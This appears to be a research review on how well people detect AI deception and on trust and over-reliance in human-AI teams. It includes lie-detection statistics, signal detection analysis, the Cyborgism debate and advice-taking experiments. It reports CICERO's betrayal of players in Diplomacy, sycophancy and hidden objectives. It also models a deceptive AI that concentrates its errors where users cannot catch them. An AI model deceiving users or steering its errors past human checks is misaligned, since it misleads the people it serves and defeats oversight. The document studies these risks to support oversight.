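# Human detection of AI deception, and trust and over-reliance in human-AI teams

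## What deception, trust and over-reliance mean, and how detection is measured

Research on human detection of AI deception covers whether people notice when an AI system misleads them, and what they do once they notice. It draws on two older fields. Psychologists have tested how well people spot one another's lies since the 1940s, and human-factors researchers have studied how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators come to depend on machines that sometimes fail. The two fields came together because people now consult large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while they write, program, diagnose and decide. A person and an AI system working on the same task form a human-AI team. People hope such teams will achieve complementarity, which means that the pair does better than either would alone.

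A model may give a team misleading output because someone instructed it to, or because it has a hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without disclosing it to the people using or testing it. Training may also have rewarded sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A person who becomes more suspicious of AI output does not necessarily become better at telling misleading output from honest output, and much of the technical vocabulary below distinguishes between these two changes.

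### Deception and manipulation

Under the traditional definition, a liar says something he believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it. This definition is hard to apply to AI because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid the dispute by defining deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

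Their best-known case is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta had tried to train CICERO to be honest, but in one game, playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England its support if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that the attack could begin. We can describe what happened without a theory of CICERO's mind, since its messages gave a human player a false belief and that belief helped CICERO win.

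Critics have argued that a language model only plays roles, or only predicts the next word without understanding it. Park and colleagues reply that, even if so, some outputs lead people to true beliefs and others to false ones, and a pattern of misleading outputs can do harm whatever is happening inside the model. They also think that some current systems may well have beliefs and goals, but their definition of deception does not depend on this. Most researchers who want to measure deception have taken a similar approach, because they can observe behaviour but mostly not intention.

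Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, formalise the behavioural approach further, drawing on the study of animal signals. They count a system's signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the system's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby brings the system an actual or potential gain. This definition doesn't require intention, but someone still has to establish what the system "believes". Unlike Park and colleagues' definition, it doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false, only to conflict with the system's. This report uses the plainer definition of deception as causing someone to hold a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's goal.

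A behavioural definition of deception has to exclude honest mistakes, which language models often make. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real reference has made an error, usually called a hallucination. Chen and colleagues would reclassify such errors as deception only if the false output becomes more likely when it benefits the system, recurs in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. Testing all three conditions requires many observations. A user who sees one wrong answer in a single conversation may not be able to tell whether it came from a gap in knowledge or from a pattern that serves some end. Experimenters can avoid this problem by instructing a model to mislead and recording when it does.

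Manipulation means steering someone's beliefs or choices covertly, or by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, whether or not any statement is false. For example, an adviser can manipulate without lying by mentioning only the facts that favour one option. Manipulation and deception overlap heavily (Park and colleagues classify CICERO's fake alliance as manipulation), but the difference matters for detection. Checking each claim against a reliable source can expose a false statement but does little to reveal that true ones were chosen selectively.

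### Trust and reliance

Researchers separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, an act, although everyday speech uses "trust" for both. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output. It also depends on workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of using the system. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but follow it anyway because checking would take too long. So if a questionnaire shows that people trust an AI system less after a warning, they may still follow its bad advice just as often.

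Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The corresponding terms for AI advice are over-reliance, which means following wrong output, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct output. One mechanism behind over-reliance is automation bias, in which people use the automated suggestion in place of their own search for evidence.

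Lee and See propose appropriate trust as the remedy, rather than more trust or less. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how sharply a person's trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, trust hardly changes even if the system gets much better or much worse. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions, as when a lawyer trusts a chatbot to tidy a paragraph but not to cite cases.

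This scheme works less well when the adviser is deceptive. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time and a person has correctly learned to rely on it about that often. This serves the person well if the errors are random, but good average calibration doesn't protect them in the cases that matter if the errors occur where the adviser's hidden objective is at stake. Lee and See hold that people need information about a system's purpose and process as well as its performance, and a track record mainly provides information about performance.

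The position paper *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes three common measures of reliance. Agreement counts how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, but it cannot distinguish someone who followed the AI from someone who would have given the same answer alone. Switch fraction counts how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice measures how far people move a numerical estimate toward the AI's. Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 55 has moved three quarters of the way, which gives a weight of 0.75.

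None of these measures alone shows whether relying on the AI was wise. To judge that, researchers need to know the correct answer and measure two more rates. The catch rate is how often a person replaces wrong AI advice with the right answer. The wrong-override rate is how often a person replaces right advice with a wrong answer. Researchers need both because someone who rejects all advice can never be misled by it but also loses a lot of good advice.

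Ibrahim and colleagues argue that older experimental designs do not work for conversations with a language model, because they required a clear separation between the person's view and the machine's. A user may accept a model's argument but reject its recommendation, or adopt its framing of the problem without noticing. This is called close coupling, in which AI output enters a person's reasoning while they are still forming a view. When there is no discrete answer to accept or reject, experimenters can still measure belief shift, the change in a person's stated belief from before a conversation to after it.

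### How well people detect human lies

People do not judge AI systems neutrally. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, proposed in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) that people presume others to be honest unless something prompts them to stop. Levine regards this presumption as adaptive because most communication is honest most of the time and believing it is efficient, although doing so leaves people vulnerable to the occasional lie. The theory grew out of an unexpected result in his first deception experiment, published with McCornack in 1990. The researchers deliberately raised suspicion in some participants, but Levine recalls that even the highly suspicious group still judged too many statements true.

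The standard measurement of human lie detection comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged one short message from each of 16 strangers, without training or equipment. Usually half the messages were lies, so guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged about 54%, correctly classifying 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Among the 292 groups with an available percentage, scores ranged from 31% to 73%, and fewer than one in seven groups exceeded 60%.

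Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect lies. Scaled by how much judges differ from one another, the average advantage over chance is about 0.40 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. Nearly everyone can detect lies slightly better than chance, but very few people do much better. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, reports a further analysis by the same pair, in which experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, and the top individual scores, around 75%, were no higher than luck alone would produce among so many guessers.

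It is less clear why people detect lies so poorly. They may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give few useful ones. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations. The first of their four meta-analyses found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence, with a correlation of 0.59. If people judge machines the same way, they may miss content that language models fabricate, because it can be as fluent and confident as the rest of the models' output.

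Other findings from this literature are harder to apply to AI. Bond and DePaulo's judges did worst with silent video and about equally well with transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound, so a chatbot's lack of a face probably does little to hinder the user. In experiments that compared the two conditions, judges with some earlier exposure to a speaker reached about 56% accuracy, against 52% without it, but across the wider set of studies judges were also more inclined to believe familiar speakers. Both results concern human speakers. The judges also had only a minute or so of a stranger's talk and nothing to check it against, whereas the user of an AI system can often look up a claim or run the code. In Levine's theory, detecting deception depends more on the content of a message in its context than on the speaker's nervousness.

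### Telling suspicion from discernment

The split between 61% and 47% shows why percentage correct can be a poor guide. A judge who called every message a lie would catch all the lies. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how dishonest a message seems to the judge from the threshold above which the judge flags it. The standard version of the theory draws the impressions left by honest and misleading messages as two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

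Two rates summarise the judge's behaviour. The hit rate, H, is the share of misleading messages that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest messages that the judge wrongly flags. The function z converts a rate into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. From these come the two quantities of interest:

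- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F). This is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is zero if the judge flags honest and misleading messages equally often.
- Threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. A positive value means that the judge is reluctant to flag, a negative value that the judge flags readily.

Suppose a group of users flags 30% of misleading answers and 5% of honest ones. After a warning appears on the screen, they flag 60% of the misleading answers and 20% of the honest ones. They now catch twice the share of misleading answers, but they also wrongly flag four times the share of honest ones.

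| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct if half the answers mislead | Correct if 1% mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 62.5% | 94% |
| After the warning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 70% | 80% |

Sensitivity has stayed at about 1.1 while the threshold has dropped from 1.08 to 0.29, so the users are more suspicious but no better at telling misleading answers from accurate ones. This same change in behaviour raises the percentage correct when misleading answers are common and lowers it when they are rare. The lower threshold may still be the better policy if a missed deception does far more harm than a needless check. But a warning that only lowers the threshold also produces more false alarms as users catch more deception.

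Bond and DePaulo found the same distinction in the human data. Average d′ across 207 groups was only 0.24. Groups that caught more lies also misjudged more truths, and Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differed much more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they told lies from truths. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) describes an extreme case, from experiments at Michigan State University and the University of Oklahoma in which AI judged whether people were lying. In one study, the AI judges identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so they called about 80% of the honest speakers liars. Those figures give a d′ of about 0.2, close to the human average, but with a threshold at the opposite extreme.

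A d′ computed from a single pair of rates can change slightly when only the threshold has moved, if the two bell curves differ in width. Small differences in d′ between conditions therefore deserve little weight.

### When deception is rare

Laboratory judges usually see as many lies as truths, but users of deployed AI systems presumably do not. The difference matters because the share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of messages that are deceptive. Suppose that 1% of messages are deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

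When 1% of messages are deceptive, raising a detector's hit rate above 90% barely increases the share of its alarms that are correct. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that caught every deceptive message would be right in about 17% of its alarms. Cutting false alarms to 0.5%, with the hit rate still at 90%, would raise that share to about 65%. Unaided people have far lower hit rates and far higher false-alarm rates than these detectors. At the average rates that Bond and DePaulo report, a person who judged a message to be a lie would be right about once in 80 times.

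Designers of industrial alarms faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers ignored how rare the danger was. An operator who has responded to many false alarms has a sensible reason to stop responding, and will then miss the real one.

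## Theory: how joining human and machine reasoning could help or hinder detection

People who write or reason with a language model often take in its suggestions while they are still making up their minds, whereas an operator hears an alarm after the machine has done its work. Theorists disagree about how this affects people's chances of noticing a misleading suggestion. Some expect people to learn from constant contact how the system normally behaves, so that they notice odd behaviour. Others think that people who have absorbed the system's output into their own thinking have little independent reasoning left to check it against.

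### The case for close coupling

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, called for "very close coupling" between people and computers at a time when someone might wait a week for a program to run. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this work while the person was reasoning. People could then explore problems they couldn't fully specify in advance, and the computer could reveal flaws in their reasoning as they went.

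In this partnership people would set the goals, propose hypotheses and evaluate the computer's contributions. They would also handle very improbable situations, which Licklider considered one of an operator's most important jobs. A rare deceptive answer is one such situation, but a person has to recognise it before they can handle it. Licklider also expected that in many tasks nobody could neatly separate the person's contribution from the computer's. In his example, a person and a computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests what the person was already inclined to do. The person will probably take that agreement as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems if the computer's precedents helped to produce the inclination.

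NicholasKees and janus revived the idea for language models in *Cyborgism* (2023). They wanted to speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, without handing that research over to autonomous AI agents. Their "cyborg" is a person who steers a language model step by step. The model should be a base model, trained only to predict how a text continues and not to be a helpful assistant. They call such a model a simulator. It will continue almost any line of thought, and according to them it has no preferences about where the text goes.

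The main example of a suitable tool in *Cyborgism* is Loom, which displays a text as a branching tree. It generates several continuations of the text so far. The person picks one, edits it or discards them all, then repeats the process from the chosen branch. In an appendix, janus describes choosing a new branch about once a paragraph, sometimes from a handful of candidates and sometimes from a hundred.

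*Cyborgism* gives two reasons to think that a cyborg would be hard to mislead. First, an agent's preferences can influence its reasoning at many points without the user seeing them, whereas in a cyborg "the human is the only one steering". Second, long practice gives the person a good working model of the system. In the appendix, janus calls cyborgs "the most powerful human overseers" because they can notice when a system behaves unexpectedly.

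The claim about oversight rests on janus's own experience, mainly about six months of intensive work with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. One oddity janus reports noticing is mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to a few stock patterns. Such patterns emerge over many samples, and someone who can spot them may still not notice that a single answer is false. The claim about steering has a deeper problem, because it holds only if the model has no aim of its own and so assumes that there is no deceiver. NicholasKees and janus themselves write that further training makes models more goal-directed, and that an AI agent's preferences are nearly always opaque to its users. The chatbots and agents that most people use have had such training.

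*Cyborgism* names three failure modes, all concerning research strategy. The method might not speed up alignment research much, since the evidence for it is largely anecdotal. It might make AI systems more capable and more like agents, because an easy way to make a tool more useful is to let it do some of the steering. Other researchers might use the same tools to build powerful AI faster, which worries NicholasKees and janus most. They also mention a separate risk, that people may build such a system and find that its agency does not come from the human, partly because nobody has a formal account of agency to test it against. This risk matters most for detection, since a person who wrongly believes they are steering has no reason to look for another influence.

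### Who is steering

Readers raised the same point in the comments under *Cyborgism*. One reader's most basic objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether the human part of a cyborg still controls the whole. A reply conceded that the project would need an answer, because its whole purpose was to keep the human fully in control. Another reply argued that the objection mattered mainly to the individual, since an AI system without goals adds no more danger than any other technology. In a discussion of control that lies somewhere between person and machine, one participant expected the combination to have goals that neither part had to begin with.

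A longer and otherwise enthusiastic comment called it false to say unconditionally that the human does the steering, because steering also happens within the passages the model writes. The small amount of information in each human choice supports this objection. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies at most three bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of eight, and choosing among a hundred supplies fewer than seven. The model supplies everything else in the paragraph, including the options. Over hundreds of choices a person can still change a text a great deal, and janus reports surprisingly precise control with very little typing, but the person can select only from the options the model offers.

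Close coupling may also make it harder for a person to remember who contributed what. Another commenter on *Cyborgism* recalled feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. janus replied that they had felt this too and had designed interfaces to bring it about. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for keeping track of where information came from. Someone who has lost track of which ideas came from the model can't discount them later if the model turns out to be unreliable.

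In Loom's favour, janus says in the same exchange that seeing many continuations side by side breaks some of the immersion, because it shows how arbitrary any one of them is. This should help when a model's errors vary at random between continuations. It would help much less against a model with a hidden objective, which could produce eight continuations that differ in wording but agree on the point that matters.

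Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, base their theory on the premise that the person is not solely in control. They use the term "symbiotic cognition" for a human and an AI system that form a single unit for acquiring knowledge, in which each compensates for the other's weaknesses and constrains the other. The human keeps responsibility for goals, values and interpretation, while the AI contributes pattern recognition and rapid synthesis of information. They argue that safety depends on how the two regulate each other, and that anyone who treats AI only as an external object to control will miss how it influences people before they begin to deliberate consciously, for instance by filtering what they read.

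People who check only finished answers may not notice what a model left out. If a summary omits an important document, it may contain nothing false to catch. Gutoreva and colleagues trace the danger to unstructured delegation, in which people hand over the evaluation of evidence along with the legwork and gradually lose the skill of evaluating it themselves. They want systems to show where claims come from, signal uncertainty, let users compare sources and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high. They argue that older principles of supervision, such as calibrated trust and a suitable level of automation, are not enough because they assume that a supervisor can always recover control. They say an AI agent may take many steps before the supervisor reacts, and may by then have changed how the supervisor thinks about the task.

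Nobody has directly tested the theory, as Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge, and the measures of coupling they suggest would not identify a healthy partnership. One is the mutual information between the human's and the AI's decisions over time, which is roughly how well one predicts the other. A person who always followed a deceptive adviser would score very high. Another is how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, but someone who rejected good and bad advice alike would diverge a great deal. Researchers would need to know the correct answers to distinguish either of these people from someone with good judgement.

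*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design scheme for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, also treats the person and the AI as a coupled system. It requires that users be able to endorse, contest and override what the AI does. But Piumsomboon notes that people may be unsure where their own intentions end and the AI's suggestions begin, so they may not see when to override it. The scheme therefore also calls for the AI to show its intent and uncertainty. A deceptive AI could show a false intent, unless the display drew on the model's internal states instead of its own reports.

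### Automatic endorsement and the extended mind

An argument from philosophy suggests that the closest kind of coupling between human and machine reasoning would leave no room for checking. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) hold that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in his notebook that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that both Otto and Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before they retrieved the address, because the notebook entry guides Otto's actions as memory guides Inga's.

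They list four features that make the notebook such a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when its contents would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers regard the last feature as arguable and the others as crucial. But someone who endorses information automatically does not check it. If an AI system became part of someone's mind in this sense, they would accept its output as readily as their own memories and come to believe its false outputs. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. On their account, Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there. They also ask whether Otto would believe information that someone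 else had planted in his notebook, and they leave the question open. Output from a deceptive AI system is like the planted entry, and Otto would go to the address the tamperer chose whether or not we say he believed it.

*Cyborgism* expresses the hope that people will learn to steer a model as if it were part of their own cognition. But if that means accepting the model's output as they accept their own memories, they give up the scrutiny that might expose a deceptive model.

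The argument has limits, however. Clark and Chalmers set out conditions for calling something a belief. They don't claim that frequent use of a resource causes people to stop checking it, which is a question for experiments. Their four features also apply to stored beliefs and not to every kind of thinking with a tool. For example, they discuss *Tetris* players who rotate a falling shape on the screen to see whether it fits. They cite an estimate that this takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 to rotate the shape mentally. They count the on-screen rotation as part of the player's thinking without requiring automatic endorsement. Similarly, a Loom user who discards most of a model's continuations is closely coupled to the model but automatically endorses very little of its output.

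Most chatbot output also differs from Otto's notebook entries because the user has never endorsed it before. The user can therefore examine a claim when it first arrives, as Otto presumably did before writing an entry. Someone who accepts information automatically when using it can still check it at other times. Otto could, for example, go through his notebook with a friend once a month. Twin Otto will discover his mistake when he reaches 51st Street and finds no museum, but a false belief with no such visible consequence could last much longer.

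### When a human check helps

However closely person and machine are coupled, the person's checking improves on the AI's own answers only under a condition that simple algebra makes exact. Let a be the share of questions that the AI answers correctly, r the person's catch rate and o their wrong-override rate. The team's final answer is right if the AI was right and the person left its answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and the person replaced its answer with the right one:

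team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)r

The AI alone would score a. Subtracting a from the team's accuracy leaves (1 − a)r − a·o, so the person helps only if

(1 − a)r > a·o

The left side is the share of all questions where the person corrects an error, and the right side is the share where they introduce one.

Suppose that the AI is right 90% of the time and that the person wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the person loses 45 of the 900 right answers. To beat the AI alone, they must correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones, so r, the share of the AI's errors that they correct, has to exceed 0.45. If r is 0.5, the team scores 0.905. If r is 0.4, it scores 0.895, slightly worse than if the person had accepted every answer.

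The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly override. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)o gives r/o > a/(1 − a), so the ratio of the catch rate to the wrong-override rate must exceed the odds that the AI is right.

| AI accuracy (a) | Catch rate to exceed if o = 0.05 | Catch rate to exceed if o = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
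| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | impossible | 0.99 |

If an AI is 99% accurate, a person who wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers makes the team less accurate than the AI alone, even if they catch every error. To achieve complementarity, the team must also outperform the person working alone. Piumsomboon notes that, in pooled experiments, teams often fail to outperform whichever of the two does better alone.

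More suspicion may not help, because it tends to raise both rates. Suppose a warning raises r from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raises o from 0.05 to 0.08. The person catches more errors, but the team's accuracy falls from 0.895 to 0.878. Gutoreva and colleagues use decision theory to draw a similar distinction between reliance loss and discrimination loss. Reliance loss comes from delegating too much or too little overall, and discrimination loss comes from failing to pick out the cases in which the AI does better than the person. People who delegate at the right overall rate can still do badly because they delegate in the wrong cases.

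The formula does not count it as a catch when a person senses that an answer is wrong but replaces it with another wrong one. In practice, that person could delay the decision or ask a colleague, so an experiment that forces a final answer may understate the value of their doubt.

### Why deliberate errors are worse than random ones

A person's catch rate is an average over the errors the AI makes, so it depends on which questions the AI gets wrong. For example, a person might correct 90% of wrong answers in their own field but only 10% in an unfamiliar one. If half of the questions come from each field and the AI's errors are split evenly between them, r is 0.5 and the team scores 0.905, as before.

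Now suppose that a deceptive AI is also right 90% of the time but puts all its errors in the unfamiliar field. The person is as skilled and careful as before, but the catch rate drops to 0.1 and the team's accuracy to 0.865. Out of 1,000 answers, the person now corrects only 10 of the AI's 100 errors and still changes 45 right answers to wrong ones.

Experience would also mislead this person about how far to trust the system. They would find it right every time they tested it on questions from their own field, although its accuracy in the unfamiliar field would be only 80%. This pattern could arise from training without anyone planning it. If the people who rate a model's answers penalise the errors they notice and reward the ones they miss, training could concentrate the remaining errors where people are worst at catching them.

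The calculation treats every error as equally harmful, so it does not show that the person should stop checking. If a deceptive answer does k times as much harm as a right answer that the person spoils, checking is worthwhile when k(1 − a)r > a·o. With a catch rate of 0.1 and the other figures unchanged, k must exceed 4.5. It might well be that high for a hidden security flaw in a bank's software, but probably not for a bad restaurant recommendation.

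### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

To correct an AI's wrong answer, a person usually needs to reach the right answer independently and then keep to it when the AI disagrees. For questions the AI gets wrong, let q be the chance that the person reaches the right answer independently, and s the chance that they then keep to it. If the AI's wrong answers never lead anyone to the right ones, the catch rate r is q times s. If q = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the catch rate is 0.48, just above the 0.45 needed in the example.

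If the person sees the AI's answer first, q may fall. Automation bias may cut their search short, and even someone who searches may look mainly at the facts the AI mentioned. If q fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the catch rate would be 0.32 and the person's checking would do more harm than good. Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's protects q, because the AI's answer can't affect a conclusion the person has already reached.

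People who write down their own answer first can also see where the AI's answer differs from it. On Levine's account, certain prompts make people stop presuming honesty, and such a difference could be one. Someone with no view of their own may read a false answer and find nothing to object to. The written answer also records what the person thought before the AI contributed, which helps with source monitoring.

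This protection can't make r much higher than the person's own knowledge allows. In an unfamiliar field where q is 0.1, the person will still miss at least nine in ten of the AI's errors. They may also stick to a wrong first answer when the AI is right, which raises o. A first view offers little protection if the AI has already chosen which documents the person reads. It also doesn't suit the exploratory work for which Licklider most wanted close coupling, because someone who can't yet formulate the problem has no answer to write down.

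## Experiments with AI advice that is honest but sometimes wrong

In experiments on advice-taking, participants first answer a question alone, then see an AI's answer and may revise their own. The researchers know the correct answer and make sure that some of the advice is wrong. They compare each participant's first and final answers to measure how far the advice moved them and whether it moved them towards the correct answer.

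| First answer | AI's advice | If the final answer is right | If the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The person resisted bad advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | The person used good advice | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | The person found the answer at the second attempt | Unclear, because the person might have stayed wrong anyway |

The design provides little information about people who start with a wrong answer, or no answer, and then receive wrong advice. These people may accept the AI's false answer, but the usual measures of over-reliance count only people who gave up a correct one.

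The AI adviser in these experiments has nothing to gain from being believed. Its errors are either a model's real mistakes or ones the experimenter scripted. Protections that work against these errors may therefore work only when the adviser is honest.

### Confidence displays

An AI system that states how sure it is gives users a reason to check some answers more closely than others. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those statements are unreliable. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 and labelled each answer as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one.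 On seven the labels were reversed, and on the other five the label was medium.

Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label fitted and by 2 points when it didn't. Fregosi and colleagues also measured how often people with a right answer switched to wrong advice, relative to how often they kept their answer. This ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. When right advice came with low confidence, people who had started out wrong rejected it far more often than they accepted it.

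Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed a mismatch between the advice and its stated confidence. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that participants just followed the confidence labels. Correct advice that was "miscalibrated" in this experiment always had the low label, so following the labels would also have led participants to reject it. The label matched whether the advice was correct in eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, barely better than chance, but participants still tended to follow it. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap between 20 points and 2.

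An AI's confidence scores are much more useful when they distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) assigned each of 110 participants to one of five AI assistants. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of falling dots and judged which of four colours was most common. After each judgement, they saw the AI's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, could revise their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in how informative their confidence was. The fifth was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence was highly informative.

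The measure of informativeness is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence score is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Li and Steyvers also worked out how well an ideal user could do. Such a user follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than the user's own, and otherwise keeps their own answer. Let h be the user's accuracy alone, a the AI's accuracy, and d the distance, in standard deviations, between the AI's confidence when right and when wrong. This d is the d′ of signal detection theory, applied to the AI's confidence instead of a person's suspicion, and the AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve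 that lies below a point. The result is:

team accuracy = h[aΦ(t) + (1 − a)Φ(t + d)] + a[1 − Φ(t)]

t = (logit h − logit a)/d − d/2

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first term covers the questions where the AI's confidence is too low, so the user keeps their own answer. The second covers the right answers the user takes from the AI. The last column of the table applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

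| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People came within four points of the ideal in every group. The ideal column assumes that a person is equally likely to be right on every question. Someone who knows which animations they saw clearly can do slightly better, which may be why the first group beat the ideal. The weakest AI helped people as much as the best of the others, because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. When the AI's confidence was useless, people were about as accurate as the AI.

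These participants learned the right answer 100 times in half an hour, so they could find out whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, and chatbots usually express confidence in words instead of a score. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of wording in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in how detailed they were and in whether they hedged or asserted.

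Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident ones also moved people along the scale but made fewer change sides. When the AI hedged heavily, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misread which side it took. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which phrases like "I'm not sure" led users to check information for themselves and made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

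### Experts with AI teammates

Most of these participants were working on unfamiliar puzzles for small payments. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who were good at the task and wanted to win. They ran two tournaments of quizbowl, a competitive form of academic trivia, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. The teams knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn their strengths from their play over 24 matches.

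One part of each match tested whether people would let an AI act without checking it. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question in this part to answer it, and a wrong answer could lose points and shut the whole team out. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after hearing about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team then asked to mute it for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them active. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the best moment, often after the agent had lost points. Another 18% came too early, by nearly ten questions on average.

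The other part followed the answer-first design. A team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of its two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81% afterwards. Choosing a correct AI answer whenever at least one of the two was correct would have scored 78%. The teams thus achieved complementarity, although the question writers had helped by designing questions to suit the different strengths of people and machines.

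When a team's first answer was right, wrong AI advice led the team to abandon it only 1.5% of the time. Under-reliance was more common, with teams missing 3.7% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one. Teams accepted wrong answers more often than the 1.5% rate suggests. In about half of all cases, they had no answer or little confidence in theirs, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of those cases. Few of these errors would count as over-reliance, because the team usually had no right answer to give up.

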